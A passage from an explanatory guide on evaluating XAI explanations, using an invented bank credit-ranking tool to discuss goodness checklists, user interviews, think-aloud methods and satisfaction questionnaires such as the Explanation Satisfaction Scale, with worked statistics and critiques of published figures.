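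The order reflects the idea that a table of feature weights does little by itself to help someone understand a system, but becomes useful next to examples of successes and failures. Users can form several theories of how the AI works from correct cases, and failures help them rule some out. Level 1 and 2 explanations may also make people more confident in a system without showing them when that confidence is misplaced.

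Unlike the checklist, the Scorecard describes what a system offers and does not judge whether an explanation is good. The Scorecard's developers warn that a higher level does not simply mean a better explanation. For example, counterfactuals count as Level 6, so the bank could move its tool from Level 1 to Level 6 by adding one sentence about the income at which the application would have passed, even if that sentence were confusing or false. The Scorecard is more useful for noticing what is missing. The bank's officers currently see neither failures nor the reasons for them, and a judge who reads the lists one at a time might not think to ask for either.

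### What the checklist leaves out

The checklist's most serious gap is that no item covers whether the explanation is true to the model. This is odd, because Hoffman (2019), in *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, put "Veridicality or Fidelity" at the top of a list of goodness criteria from the literature. XAITK likewise describes good explanations as "veridical or accurate with respect to the thing being explained".

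The item on accuracy concerns whether a judge can learn from the explanation how accurate the software is, so it doesn't fill this gap. If the bank's tool added "This ranking is 95% reliable" to every list, a judge could answer yes whether or not the figure was true. Adding an item on faithfulness wouldn't help either, because only tests on the model can show whether an explanation is faithful. The developers should give the judges only explanations that have passed those tests.

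The checklist also omits clarity and precision, even though Hoffman and colleagues name them as the factors the literature agrees on. It omits internal consistency too, which XAITK includes among the marks of a good explanation. The self-refuting explanation of reoffending might even get a yes for letting the judge know how trustworthy the system is, since it gives the judge good reason to distrust it. A bank that wants to claim that its explanations are clear and consistent will have to add its own items.

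The wording is also a problem, because judges are supposed to assess the explanation apart from its use, but two of the items refer to what "helps me", and one of these is about knowing how to use the tool. An XAI researcher who has never approved a loan can answer only as a researcher. The bank could change "me" to "a credit officer with two years' experience", but then the judge has to guess what would help that officer. Lending specialists will guess better, though they may know so much that they fill in gaps in the explanation without noticing. Judges can also explain their answers as they go, as biomedical researchers did in *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system* (Johs, 2024).

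All seven items also have close counterparts in the 2018 version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which adds only one item, about usefulness to the user's goals. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say the two differ in who answers and when. The overlap lets the bank compare judges' and officers' answers item by item and find specific disagreements, such as when the judges find the list detailed enough but the officers don't. But it also means that the checklist asks judges whether an explanation is "satisfying", which, under the distinction between goodness and satisfaction, is for users to judge.

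There is little evidence that the checklist is reliable or valid. XAITK states that data on its reliability "would be of value". It also states that researchers have evaluated the checklist's validity, but the validity tests published with it in the 2018 report were of the satisfaction scale. Mamun's kappas are for other criteria, so they don't show how reliable the checklist is. Anyone who uses it should therefore measure agreement between raters on their own explanations and not assume that it has already been shown to be good enough.

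### Why it is still worth using

These faults matter less if the bank uses the checklist to find problems rather than to certify success. If two judges each spent three minutes per explanation (an invented estimate), they would need two hours apiece to rate 40 explanations. If both say that none of the lists shows how accurate the tool is, the bank has found an important problem in four hours of work. Kappa can't be calculated for that item because every answer is the same, but the bank doesn't need it to see that the template lacks an accuracy figure. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, people also rated certainty the most important quality for supporting decisions, so the bank would have good reason to add the figure before testing the list on officers.

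Precision matters even less when developers use the checklist as a reminder while designing. Dodge and Burnett point out that user interface designers have long relied on similar guidelines and structured walkthroughs because they can't run a user study for every decision.

A yes on the checklist is less informative than a no, because an explanation that passes may still not help the officers. Mamun therefore calls user testing the gold standard and presents the goodness assessment as an early check on an unfinished design.

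Mamun's explanations did well in a later experiment with 69 students. Those who used the website answered 65% of questions about the classifier correctly, compared with 54% for those who browsed the classifier's results directly, and the two groups took about the same time. That fits the raters' favourable assessment, but Mamun did not test any explanations that the raters as a group had marked down, so the experiment can't show that the criteria pick out the more helpful ones. The bank could check this in a small pilot study that includes a version of the list its judges rejected. If officers did just as well with the rejected version, the bank would have reason to stop using those judgements to choose between designs.

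## Interviewing users and having them think aloud

An officer who rates the three-feature list 2 out of 5 for detail thinks something is missing, but the rating doesn't show what. An officer who rates it 5 may have misread it. The bank can only find out what is missing, or whether the list was misread, by talking to the officers.

### What people read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about explanations much like the bank's. An AI model had given an application for a higher credit card limit a score of 31, and participants saw three explanations of that score, one at a time. The first listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. The second was a counterfactual, which gave the smallest changes that would produce a better score. The third was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one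 feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had affected the score most, whether a particular feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that feature increased, and what the applicant could change to score 50. After every answer, they asked how the participant had arrived at it. Participants could use only the explanation they were shown, and none of the three explanations contained the answers to all four questions, so the correct response was sometimes that they couldn't tell.

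Participants rarely gave that response. They correctly read what an explanation showed directly, but guessed at what it didn't show. Four of the nine thought that a feature's contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One of them reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". This would have been bad advice if one of those features had been debt. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked features by the slope or shape of the curves, which don't show how much each feature contributed to the current score.

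A satisfaction questionnaire probably wouldn't have shown this, because the participants didn't realise they were guessing. A test would have shown which answers were wrong, but not the assumptions behind them.

The interviews also suggested that showing all three explanations on one screen may not correct misreadings. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot built on a large language model, which answered questions by fetching a suitable explanation, often left the misreadings in place too, because it never pointed out what was wrong with them. Xuan and colleagues then built a version that did, and in an online study with 316 people it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise what they could not learn from an explanation.

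People also make up reasons for highlighted words. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025), eight people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They saw a classifier's prediction with its most predictive words highlighted, either with or without a reason written by a language model, such as that fake reviews often name places and brands prominently. In interviews afterwards, all eight said the highlights alone had confused them. Some had ignored the highlights, and others had invented their own theories of why those words mattered. Seven of the eight accepted written reasons that matched their own rules of thumb and rejected others. The interviews give some evidence of how people use such reasons, but they don't test whether the reasons are faithful to the classifier. Qu and colleagues treat the reasons as hypotheses.

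### Thinking aloud during use

In a think-aloud session, the officer works through applications and says whatever comes to mind while a researcher listens. This catches confusion the officer might forget an hour later. It can also expose faults in the study itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* asked five people, aged 24 to 66, to start thinking aloud while they read the instructions and to mention anything unclear.

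The wording of the request to think aloud matters. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of a chatbot, told participants "You are not being tested" and encouraged them to admit when they felt confused or frustrated. It also asked them to explain why they were doing each thing, which is riskier.

In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) explain the risk using a standard division of speech into three levels. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, such as the steps of a sum. At Level 2, they put images or abstract ideas into words. At Level 3, they give reasons or describe feelings, which they have to retrieve from memory or work out on the spot. A review they cite found that, across 47 studies, speech at Levels 1 and 2 made tasks take longer but did not otherwise affect performance. In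 27 studies where people also gave explanations, whether they spoke accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance.

One reason may be that people who have to justify a choice start looking for the option that is easiest to defend. This is a particular problem when studying explanations. The bank's list gives officers three ready-made reasons, so an officer who has to justify every decision aloud may rely on it much more than usual.

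Even strict thinking aloud can affect how well people perform. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes while the computer interrupted some of the tasks. Thinking aloud affected how often and how quickly they solved the codes, but the effect depended on the type of interruption. Credit officers get interrupted too, so the bank should measure their speed and accuracy in separate, silent sessions.

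The researcher should say little during the think-aloud sessions. Hertzum and Holmegaard's participants first practised on simple tasks, such as counting the windows in a friend's home, and then the experimenter only reminded them to "keep talking". The bank should wait until afterwards to ask officers for their reasons. It should also expect gaps in what they report, since experienced officers do some steps so automatically that they have no conscious thoughts to describe.

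### Interviewing afterwards

Interviews can be structured, with fixed questions, or unstructured, with the participant largely choosing the topics. Johs, Agosto and Weber (2020), in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that most are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a list of questions but can reorder them and follow up on interesting answers.

Replaying the session helps people remember. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a prototype that flags possible manipulation by a chatbot. The moderator stayed silent during the conversation and noted moments to return to, then went through the transcript with the participant. The moderator first asked what the assistant had been trying to achieve, and only then asked about particular flags, with questions like "What did you think when this appeared?"

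However, participants filled in the final questionnaire after this walkthrough, so the discussion could have changed their answers. The bank should collect ratings before the interview. Any test of understanding should also come first because, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, explaining something aloud improves people's understanding of it.

A guide for the credit officer might look like this, with an invented rating in the last question:

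| Question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| "Tell me why the tool ranked this one low." | The officer's own account, before any hints |
| "What did you do when the list appeared?" | Whether they used it at all |
| "What did you want to know that wasn't on the screen?" | What is missing |
| "Debt is first on the list. What do you take that to mean?" | How they read the order |
| "What would happen to the ranking if the debt were lower? How did you arrive at that?" | Whether they read more into the list than it contains |
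| "You gave the list 2 out of 5 for detail. What were you thinking of?" | The reason for a rating |

The open questions come first because the specific ones reveal what the interviewer is interested in. Once the officer has heard a question about debt, they are more likely to mention debt.

If the interviewer had begun with "Did the three features help you understand the ranking?", an officer who never looked at the list could politely say "Yes, they were useful", and the interviewer would have no reason to ask more. If asked instead what they did when the list appeared, the same officer might say that they went straight to the payment history. Asking "Was the list confusing?" can lead officers in the other direction, by inviting them to find a problem they hadn't noticed.

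Qu and colleagues asked participants whether they found the highlighted words helpful, and then how or why not. The participants criticised the highlights, so they can't have been too polite to criticise anything. The researchers also asked much the same question about the written reasons, but these came from their own method, so favourable answers are harder to trust. An interviewer from outside the development team would help, as would asking for an example each time an officer says something was useful.

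Officers may also invent reasons without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who can't remember why they rejected an application will usually still give an explanation when asked. If an officer claims to have weighed all three features but the recording shows that they accepted the ranking two seconds after the list appeared, the bank should rely on the recording. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, the wrong answers are good evidence that people misread the explanations, but participants may have made up some of their reasoning when asked for it.

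### Drawing out a mental model

Interviews and thinking aloud are two of the ways to study a user's mental model. Hoffman and colleagues compare these methods:

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Speaks while working | Rich detail | Slow to transcribe and analyse |
| Thinking aloud with questions | Also answers questions during the task | Can target particular points | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
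| Retrospection | Describes their reasoning after the task | Can be rich or quick, and helps the user learn | People overestimate their understanding |
| Structured interview | Answers set questions | Can target parts of the mental model | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Shows how the user relates concepts | Reveals little about processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own view | Quick | People overestimate their understanding |
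| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | Exposes wrong or oversimplified beliefs | Someone has to plant the errors, and users may explain them away |
| Prediction | Predicts outputs and says why | Quick | Needs carefully chosen cases, and the reasons need analysis |
| Diagramming | Draws how the system works | Thorough | Takes time |
| ShadowBox | Criticises an explanation, then compares notes with an expert's | Quick | May miss much of the mental model |

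They recommend using more than one method because the results may not match. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. Only 10 to 12 representative participants need to do these tasks. If the quality of their mental models correlates with their performance, later studies can measure performance alone. Dodge and Burnett chose retrospection and prediction for their group's research because these seemed best suited to quantitative study.

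To score what people say, a researcher can break it into propositions and compare them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues find six propositions in an expert's explanation of cruise control, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. By this measure, a user who mentions three of the six has a mental model that is 50% complete. A user who adds four false propositions to the same three gets the same score, so the researcher should count false propositions separately.

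### Asking what people thought the questions meant

Cognitive interviewing examines the questionnaire by asking participants how they understood each item and how they chose their answer. An officer might agree that the list "seems complete" because all three lines have text in them. The bank could not use that rating to judge whether the list omits important features. Cognitive interviews are also useful for piloting new items.

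Johs's 2024 dissertation, *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, combined thinking aloud, a checklist and interviews. Biomedical researchers thought aloud as they reviewed each of four explanatory texts created for a biomedical AI system, then completed the Explanation Goodness Checklist and explained each choice. Finally, Johs interviewed them about the checklist's criteria and about relevance, which is not one of its seven items. In a separate literature review, Johs had found that goodness, relevance and usefulness were the concepts researchers used most often to measure explanation quality in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones.

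The order of the steps is a strength because people can react to a text before the checklist influences what they look for. A complaint at that stage that fits none of the items points to a gap in the checklist. However, explaining every yes or no is Level 3 speech, which could change the answers. For example, someone who has to justify calling a text "sufficiently detailed" may become stricter. Comparing these answers with those of a second group that filled in the checklist silently would show whether this happens.

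Johs presents the procedure as a way to evaluate explanations, and the bank could use it with lending specialists. But the biomedical researchers in Johs's study were both experts in the field and potential users of such a system, so their answers may mix an expert's assessment of the text with a user's view of it.

### From transcripts to findings

Researchers usually analyse transcripts by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages. If an officer said "Debt counted against them, so more debt would push them down" (an invented quotation), a coder might label it "infers effect of change". The coder might label a remark that "account activity" could mean anything "unclear feature name". The coder then groups related codes into broader themes and checks the themes against the transcripts, as Xuan and colleagues did.

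Ideally, a second person independently codes some of the transcripts using the same definitions, and the researchers calculate agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa. In Qu and colleagues' study, one author did the whole analysis. Another coder might have disagreed about which participants evaluated the written reasons carefully and which merely liked some of them.

Findings need both quotations and counts. A quotation shows concretely how someone misread an explanation, but that person may be the only one who did. Xuan and colleagues list which participants made each assumption, so readers can check how widespread it was. With few participants, the counts are still rough. If seven of nine people misread the counterfactual, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would do so runs from about 40% to 97%.

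Counts are also hard to interpret when people answered different questions, which is typical of semi-structured interviews, according to the interview guide in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). If three of ten officers mention that the list has no accuracy figure, the other seven may also want one but have had no reason to bring it up. Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking everyone the same four questions about each explanation.

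They stopped recruiting after nine people because later interviews had added no substantially new patterns. That is reasonable for finding common misreadings, but a misreading that affects 10% of users has a 39% chance of not appearing in nine interviews. The participants were also alike in that all had applied for a credit card and none had formal training in machine learning. The bank should interview both new and experienced officers before it decides that more interviews would add nothing new.

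Johs and colleagues ask researchers to report the type of interview, the main questions, and the evidence for and against the major findings. Of the six interview studies in their review, three did not specify the format and only two named any method of analysis. *The Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* likewise says that reports of cognitive interviews often omit critical details of the procedure. Evidence against a finding can itself be useful. For example, if ten of twelve officers misread the list, the other two may have noticed something on the screen that the bank could make more prominent.

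## Using an existing satisfaction questionnaire

Interviews with a dozen officers can show how people misread the three-feature list, but not whether officers are more satisfied with one version than another. To compare groups, the bank needs every officer to answer the same questions on the same scale. It should first check whether an existing questionnaire fits, because it would have to test any questions it wrote itself.

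### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in their 2018 report. Users rate each of its eight statements on a five-point scale from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The right-hand column shows invented answers for one officer about the bank's list.

| Statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| The user understands from the explanation how the tool works | 4 |
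| The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| It has enough detail | 2 |
| It seems complete | 3 |
| It tells the user how to use the tool | 3 |
| It is useful to the user's goals | 4 |
| It shows how accurate the tool is | 1 |
| It lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to | 2 |

Adding up the answers gives a score between 8 and 40, with 24 for someone who is neutral about everything. This officer finds the list satisfying and useful but scores 23, which suggests mild dissatisfaction. The total is low mainly because the list has little detail and gives no indication of the tool's accuracy. The bank should report the average for each item as well as the total.

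In the bank's study, officers should fill in the scale after they finish all 20 applications. The items refer to "this explanation", but each officer will have seen 20 lists, so the instructions should tell officers to rate the lists as a whole.

In the bank's three-group study, officers who saw no explanation can't answer any of these items, so the bank can use the scale only to compare officers who saw the real list with those who saw the placebic explanation. If both groups are equally satisfied, the list's content probably isn't what satisfies the officers who saw it.

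### Calculating Cronbach's alpha

If all eight items reflect the same feeling, an officer who gives a high answer to one should tend to give high answers to the others. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the items vary together. For a questionnaire with k items:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the officers' answers to each of the eight items have a variance of 1, so the item variances sum to 8, and their total scores have a variance of 32 (all invented). Then:

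alpha = 8 ÷ 7 × (1 − 8 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.86

If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, which is 8, and alpha would be 0. The other 24 in the variance of the totals comes from items rising and falling together. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, treat an alpha of 0.7 or more as high consistency.

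The bank can also use alpha to estimate how precise a single score is. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of the totals times √(1 − alpha), which here is 5.7 × 0.38, or about 2.1 points. An officer's score of 23 is therefore uncertain by about 4 points either way, so a gap of 3 points between two officers is weak evidence that their satisfaction differs.

A high alpha is easy to overrate, partly because alpha rises with the number of items. If the bank added ten more items that correlated with the rest just as well, alpha would go from 0.86 to 0.93. A high alpha also doesn't prove that the items measure only one thing. Suppose the first four items in the table correlate at 0.7 with each other, as do the last four, but items from different halves correlate at only 0.2. Alpha would still be 0.85, even though the scale measured two fairly separate opinions, one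 about the explanation's content and one about its practical use. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, would find both groups.

### How Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale

Hoffman and colleagues started with nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of DARPA-funded XAI researchers whether each one was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Most of the 35 were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers, and only three were psychologists.

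They summarised the votes with the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. In the standard version, which Scribbr's *What Is Content Validity?* sets out, only "essential" votes count:

ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If 25 of 35 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (25 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5, or 0.43. A ratio of 1 means that every expert called the item essential, 0 means that half did, and −1 means that none did.

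Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes as well, which makes the test much easier to pass. If all 35 experts had called an item useful but not essential, it would have scored −1 under Lawshe's rule and 1 under theirs. Experts answering at random would choose "essential" or "useful" two times in three, for a ratio of 0.33. The average ratios were 0.43 for people with PhDs, 0.43 for researchers, 0.57 for others and 0.60 for computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum, but argue that 0.43 is acceptable with a panel this large. Larger panels do justify a lower threshold when only "essential" votes count, but when "useful" votes count too, 0.43 is not far above the 0.33 expected from random answers.

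Many of the experts found the item about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only item where agreement meant dissatisfaction, so someone who agrees with everything without reading it now scores a perfect 40. None of the remaining items measures whether an explanation is too long, either. This matters because in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and low satisfaction was more common at both ends.

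Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 but don't say whose answers they used. If they used the experts' votes, the figure shows that experts who valued one item tended to value the others, not that satisfied users answer consistently.

Finally, they tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers from the institute where Hoffman works then rated explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This was an easy test, because none of the explanations was about the output of an XAI system and the bad versions were bad in several ways at once.

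### Problems with the published figures

Several of these results can't be correct as printed. For the difference between good and bad explanations, the 2018 report gives F(1,6) = .455 and p < .08. F increases with the size of the difference between conditions relative to the variation among people, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanation quality had no effect. An F of 0.455 would give a p of about 0.53, while 4.55 would give 0.077. The printed means and standard deviations (3.40 and 11.46) also produce an F of 4.55 if four people rated good explanations and four rated bad ones. The decimal point is almost certainly in the wrong place. The corrected result is still not significant at the usual 5% level, and it is based on four people per group.

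The mean of 42.75 is harder to explain, because eight items can't add up to more than 40. The nine-item trial version could reach 45, but no four whole-number scores of 45 or less have both the printed mean and the printed standard deviation. Perhaps each volunteer rated two explanations and the researchers added the two scores. In that case the maximum would be 80, and the supposedly good explanations would have averaged only 2.7 out of 5 per item, which is below neutral.

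The report also gives an average correlation between items of 0.71, which would make alpha about 0.95 for eight items with similar variances. An alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.43. The researchers may have mislabelled the average correlation between each item and the *total*, which would be roughly 0.71 if alpha were 0.86.

The 2023 journal article, *Measures for explainable AI*, leaves out all these figures, so it doesn't correct them. The 2018 report concluded that the scale "is valid", but the article describes the researchers' own tests as "small-scale, targeted studies" and calls for psychometric research on how well such scales measure. Its table of the scale has only seven items and omits the one on when to trust the tool. Anyone who uses the scale should therefore state which version they used. Dividing the total by the number of items puts scores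 from both versions on a scale from 1 to 5, though the averages still cover slightly different questions.

In the published tests, XAI researchers found the items sensible. The tests give little evidence that the scale can detect the kind of difference the bank cares about, such as the effect of adding an accuracy figure to the list.

### What later studies found

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used all eight items and found an alpha of 0.746. That is acceptable, but it implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.27. Alpha depends on the people and the explanations as well as the questionnaire, so the bank should calculate it from its own officers' answers rather than quote 0.86.

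Evidence about the factors behind satisfaction comes mainly from related questionnaires. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used short scales for six qualities of explanations, including satisfaction, understandability and trust, and collected 996 ratings from 166 people. The satisfaction scale was internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.86. However, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, which is far too high for two separate qualities by the study's own criterion. The researchers still treated them as separate because earlier work does.

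A correlation that high makes sense if satisfaction is the feeling of having understood, as Hoffman and colleagues define it. But a bank that asks its officers about both will probably measure the same opinion twice.

### Three alternatives

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller proposed the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), adapting it from a popular usability questionnaire. They use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps a particular user understand causes. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) presents a test for comparing explanations from different explainable AI methods. Wijekoon and colleagues designed the XEQ scale for interactions in which a user gets several explanations, for example from a chatbot.

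| Questionnaire | Items | Purpose | Evidence from its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8, or 7 in the 2023 article | Whether users feel they understand a system from its explanations | 35 experts judged the items and eight volunteers rated explanations |
| System Causability Scale | 10 | How well explanations and their interface help users understand causes | One doctor rated one tool |
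| Vilone and Longo's test | Several | How people judge several aspects of an XAI method's explanations | A pilot study, then a refined version with factor analysis, alpha and a comparison with computed metrics |
| XEQ scale | 18 | The quality of a whole interaction with an explained system | 13 experts judged the items, 238 people rated interactions and 35 did so again four weeks later |

#### The System Causability Scale

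The score on this scale is the sum of ten answers, each from 1 to 5, divided by 50. A doctor used it to rate a heart disease risk calculator, and the answers summed to 43, for a score of 0.86. Holzinger and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it isn't evidence that the scale is reliable.

Scores on the System Causability Scale are easy to misread because the lowest possible score is 0.2, not 0, and someone who is neutral about everything scores 0.6. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average score. That number seems to come from the original usability questionnaire, where the average is about 68 out of 100, but answers there are rescaled so that the lowest score is 0. Equally favourable answers on the System Causability Scale would score 0.74, and nobody has shown that this is the average for explanations.

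Some of the items also fit poorly outside medicine. One is about whether the user needed further references, such as "medical guidelines". *APOLLO* (2024), a study of warnings about phishing emails, kept that wording. Another item is about changing the level of detail on demand, which the bank never meant its fixed list to allow. An officer who answers that item with 1 instead of 5 lowers the score by 0.08.

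*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version of the questionnaire, for which a panel of experts judged the items. The researchers dropped the item on whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because its content validity ratio fell below their minimum of 0.49. They also reworded three others. An Italian score therefore covers nine items and is not directly comparable with an English one.

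#### Vilone and Longo's test

Vilone and Longo did more of the standard development work. They tried out a first version, revised it, checked which items varied together, and calculated alpha. They also compared people's answers with quantitative metrics. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but it can't prove that the questionnaire is valid, because a metric such as the length of an explanation is itself a stand-in for quality.

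*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) introduces two questionnaires that measure how well people understand a single input feature, one with eight items for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. The bank could use the numerical version to find out whether officers know what "account activity" means. If they don't, a low satisfaction score may be due to the feature's name rather than the explanation.

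#### The XEQ scale

Wijekoon and colleagues collected 33 items from earlier instruments, including all eight from the satisfaction scale, and added seven about interaction. They merged and reworded these into 32 items. Thirteen XAI experts rated each item's relevance, and the researchers kept the 18 that at least ten experts considered relevant. The resulting scale has four dimensions: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement.

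They then asked 238 students and people in social or low-cost housing to explore a prepared interaction with a course adviser or a welfare system. Some saw a good version and others a deliberately poor one, in which the explanations were less varied and didn't match what the user wanted to know. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Alpha was 0.96. When 35 of the students repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their new scores correlated at 0.76 with their first scores.

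This is the strongest evidence for any of the four questionnaires, but it has weaknesses. A statistical model that used the 18 answers to predict which version someone had seen was right only 63% of the time, when chance is 50%. The reported difference of 1.76 standard deviations should have allowed about 81% accuracy, so the true difference is probably smaller. The factor analysis also produced one dominant factor. The researchers argue that their four dimensions underlie it, but the bank would be safer reporting the total score than claiming that an interaction was good for learning but poor for engagement.

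That single factor is consistent with the near-perfect correlation between satisfaction and understandability in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. People seem to form one general opinion of an explanation, which strongly influences their answer to each question.

### Choosing a questionnaire

The choice depends first on what the bank wants to claim. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is the closest match for a claim that the three-feature list satisfies officers. Its validation is weak, but its items cover what officers think of the explanation and take only a few minutes to answer. The XEQ scale would be a better choice if the bank replaced the list with a chatbot that answered follow-up questions. Vilone and Longo's test suits a bank that is still deciding between explanation methods. The System Causability Scale would make sense if officers could adjust the explanations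 and the bank cared whether they understood causes. Another option is a 30-item questionnaire by Silva and colleagues. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, reports that it was tested with 286 participants.

The bank should then check whether an officer could sensibly answer each item. The satisfaction scale has no item on whether a suggested change is feasible, which matters for counterfactual explanations. An officer might find "raise your income by £15,000" clear and complete but useless to the applicant. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, people who rated a suggestion as infeasible also tended to be dissatisfied with it.

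Keeping the published wording makes it easier to compare results with other studies, and even a small change can alter what an item measures. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used all eight satisfaction items but replaced "my goals" with "the intended goals". An officer might think the list serves the bank's intended goals but not their own. If too many items need rewording, the bank is effectively writing a new questionnaire and has to test it as one.

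None of the four questionnaires has a validated pass mark, so an average of 3.6 out of 5 doesn't show that an explanation is good enough. Comparing averages can show that officers prefer one version to another, if both groups answered the same items under the same conditions.

### Averaging the answers

Holzinger and colleagues warn that answers to Likert items are ordinal, meaning they have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. The step from "I agree somewhat" to "I agree strongly" may be a bigger change of opinion than the step from neutral to "I agree somewhat". An average treats both steps as equal, and so does Holzinger and colleagues' own scoring formula.

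Uneven steps between ratings can change which version has the higher average. In an invented example, ten officers rate version A of the list and ten others rate version B on the item about detail. Version A gets a 4 from everyone, while version B gets a 5 from six officers and a 2 from four. Version A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.8. But if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, a 5 should count as a 6, and version B has the higher average, 4.4 to 4.0.

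The bank can check for this by comparing, for each answer, the share of officers who chose that answer or a higher one. Here 60% gave version B a 5 and nobody gave version A a 5, but everyone gave version A at least a 4, compared with only 60% for version B. Each version leads at one of these answers, so which one has the higher average depends on the distances between answers. If one version led or tied at every answer, it would have the higher average whatever those distances were.

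For a single item, the bank should therefore publish the full distribution of answers and compare groups with a test that uses only their order, such as the Mann–Whitney test. Averaging is easier to defend for the total of eight items, because totals have many more possible values and no single step between answers dominates them. But averaging still assumes that the steps are equal, so the bank should run the order-based test on the totals too. If the two analyses disagree, the difference in satisfaction depends too much on the choice of analysis to justify a decision.

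## Writing a questionnaire for a particular task

Suppose the bank adds a line to each three-feature list showing how certain the tool is. On the satisfaction scale, officers who see the line score one point higher on average on the item about when to trust the tool, and the same as before on the other seven items. In the invented figures behind the alpha of 0.86, each item had a variance of 1 and the total had a variance of 32. The improvement is therefore one standard deviation on that item but less than a fifth of a standard deviation on the total. The bank could detect it with about 16 officers per group if it had chosen the item as its measure in advance, but would need about 500 per group if it used the total.

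The total isn't always the less sensitive measure. If the new line raised every answer by a point, the total would rise by eight, and about eight officers per group would be enough to detect the change. But when the bank expects a change to help with only one thing, answers about everything else can hide the effect in the total, and the bank may be better off writing its own items.

### From a decision to an item

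The bank should start from the decision it wants the explanation to support. Its officers don't have time to check every application by hand, so they choose which rankings to accept and which to investigate. To choose well, an officer needs to know what each feature means, how certain the tool is, whether it tends to misjudge this kind of applicant, and whether the list omits anything important. Each of these can become one questionnaire item. The bank doesn't need to write items about effort, because NASA-TLX covers workload.

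The item about the decision itself takes more work. The table shows three successive rewrites of "The explanation is useful".

| Version | What is still wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The explanation is useful." | Officers may have different uses in mind, such as writing to a rejected applicant |
| "The list of features is useful for judging applications." | Judging an application involves several decisions |
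| "The list helped me decide which applications to check by hand." | Officers have to guess how they would have decided without the list |
| "I could tell which applications to check by hand." | It records only whether officers feel that they could tell |

The last version doesn't mention the list, so officers who saw no explanation can answer it too. The bank can then compare all three groups, and officers no longer have to estimate the list's effect themselves.

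*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) had the problem that this wording avoids. The study tested a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The control group saw only the result, such as "John is over the limit", but still had to rate "this explanation" on the satisfaction scale. Their average was 25.86 out of 40, compared with 22.79 for people who also saw a cause, such as the number of drinks. The difference was not statistically significant, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were, because it is unclear what the control group was rating.

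### Faults in wording

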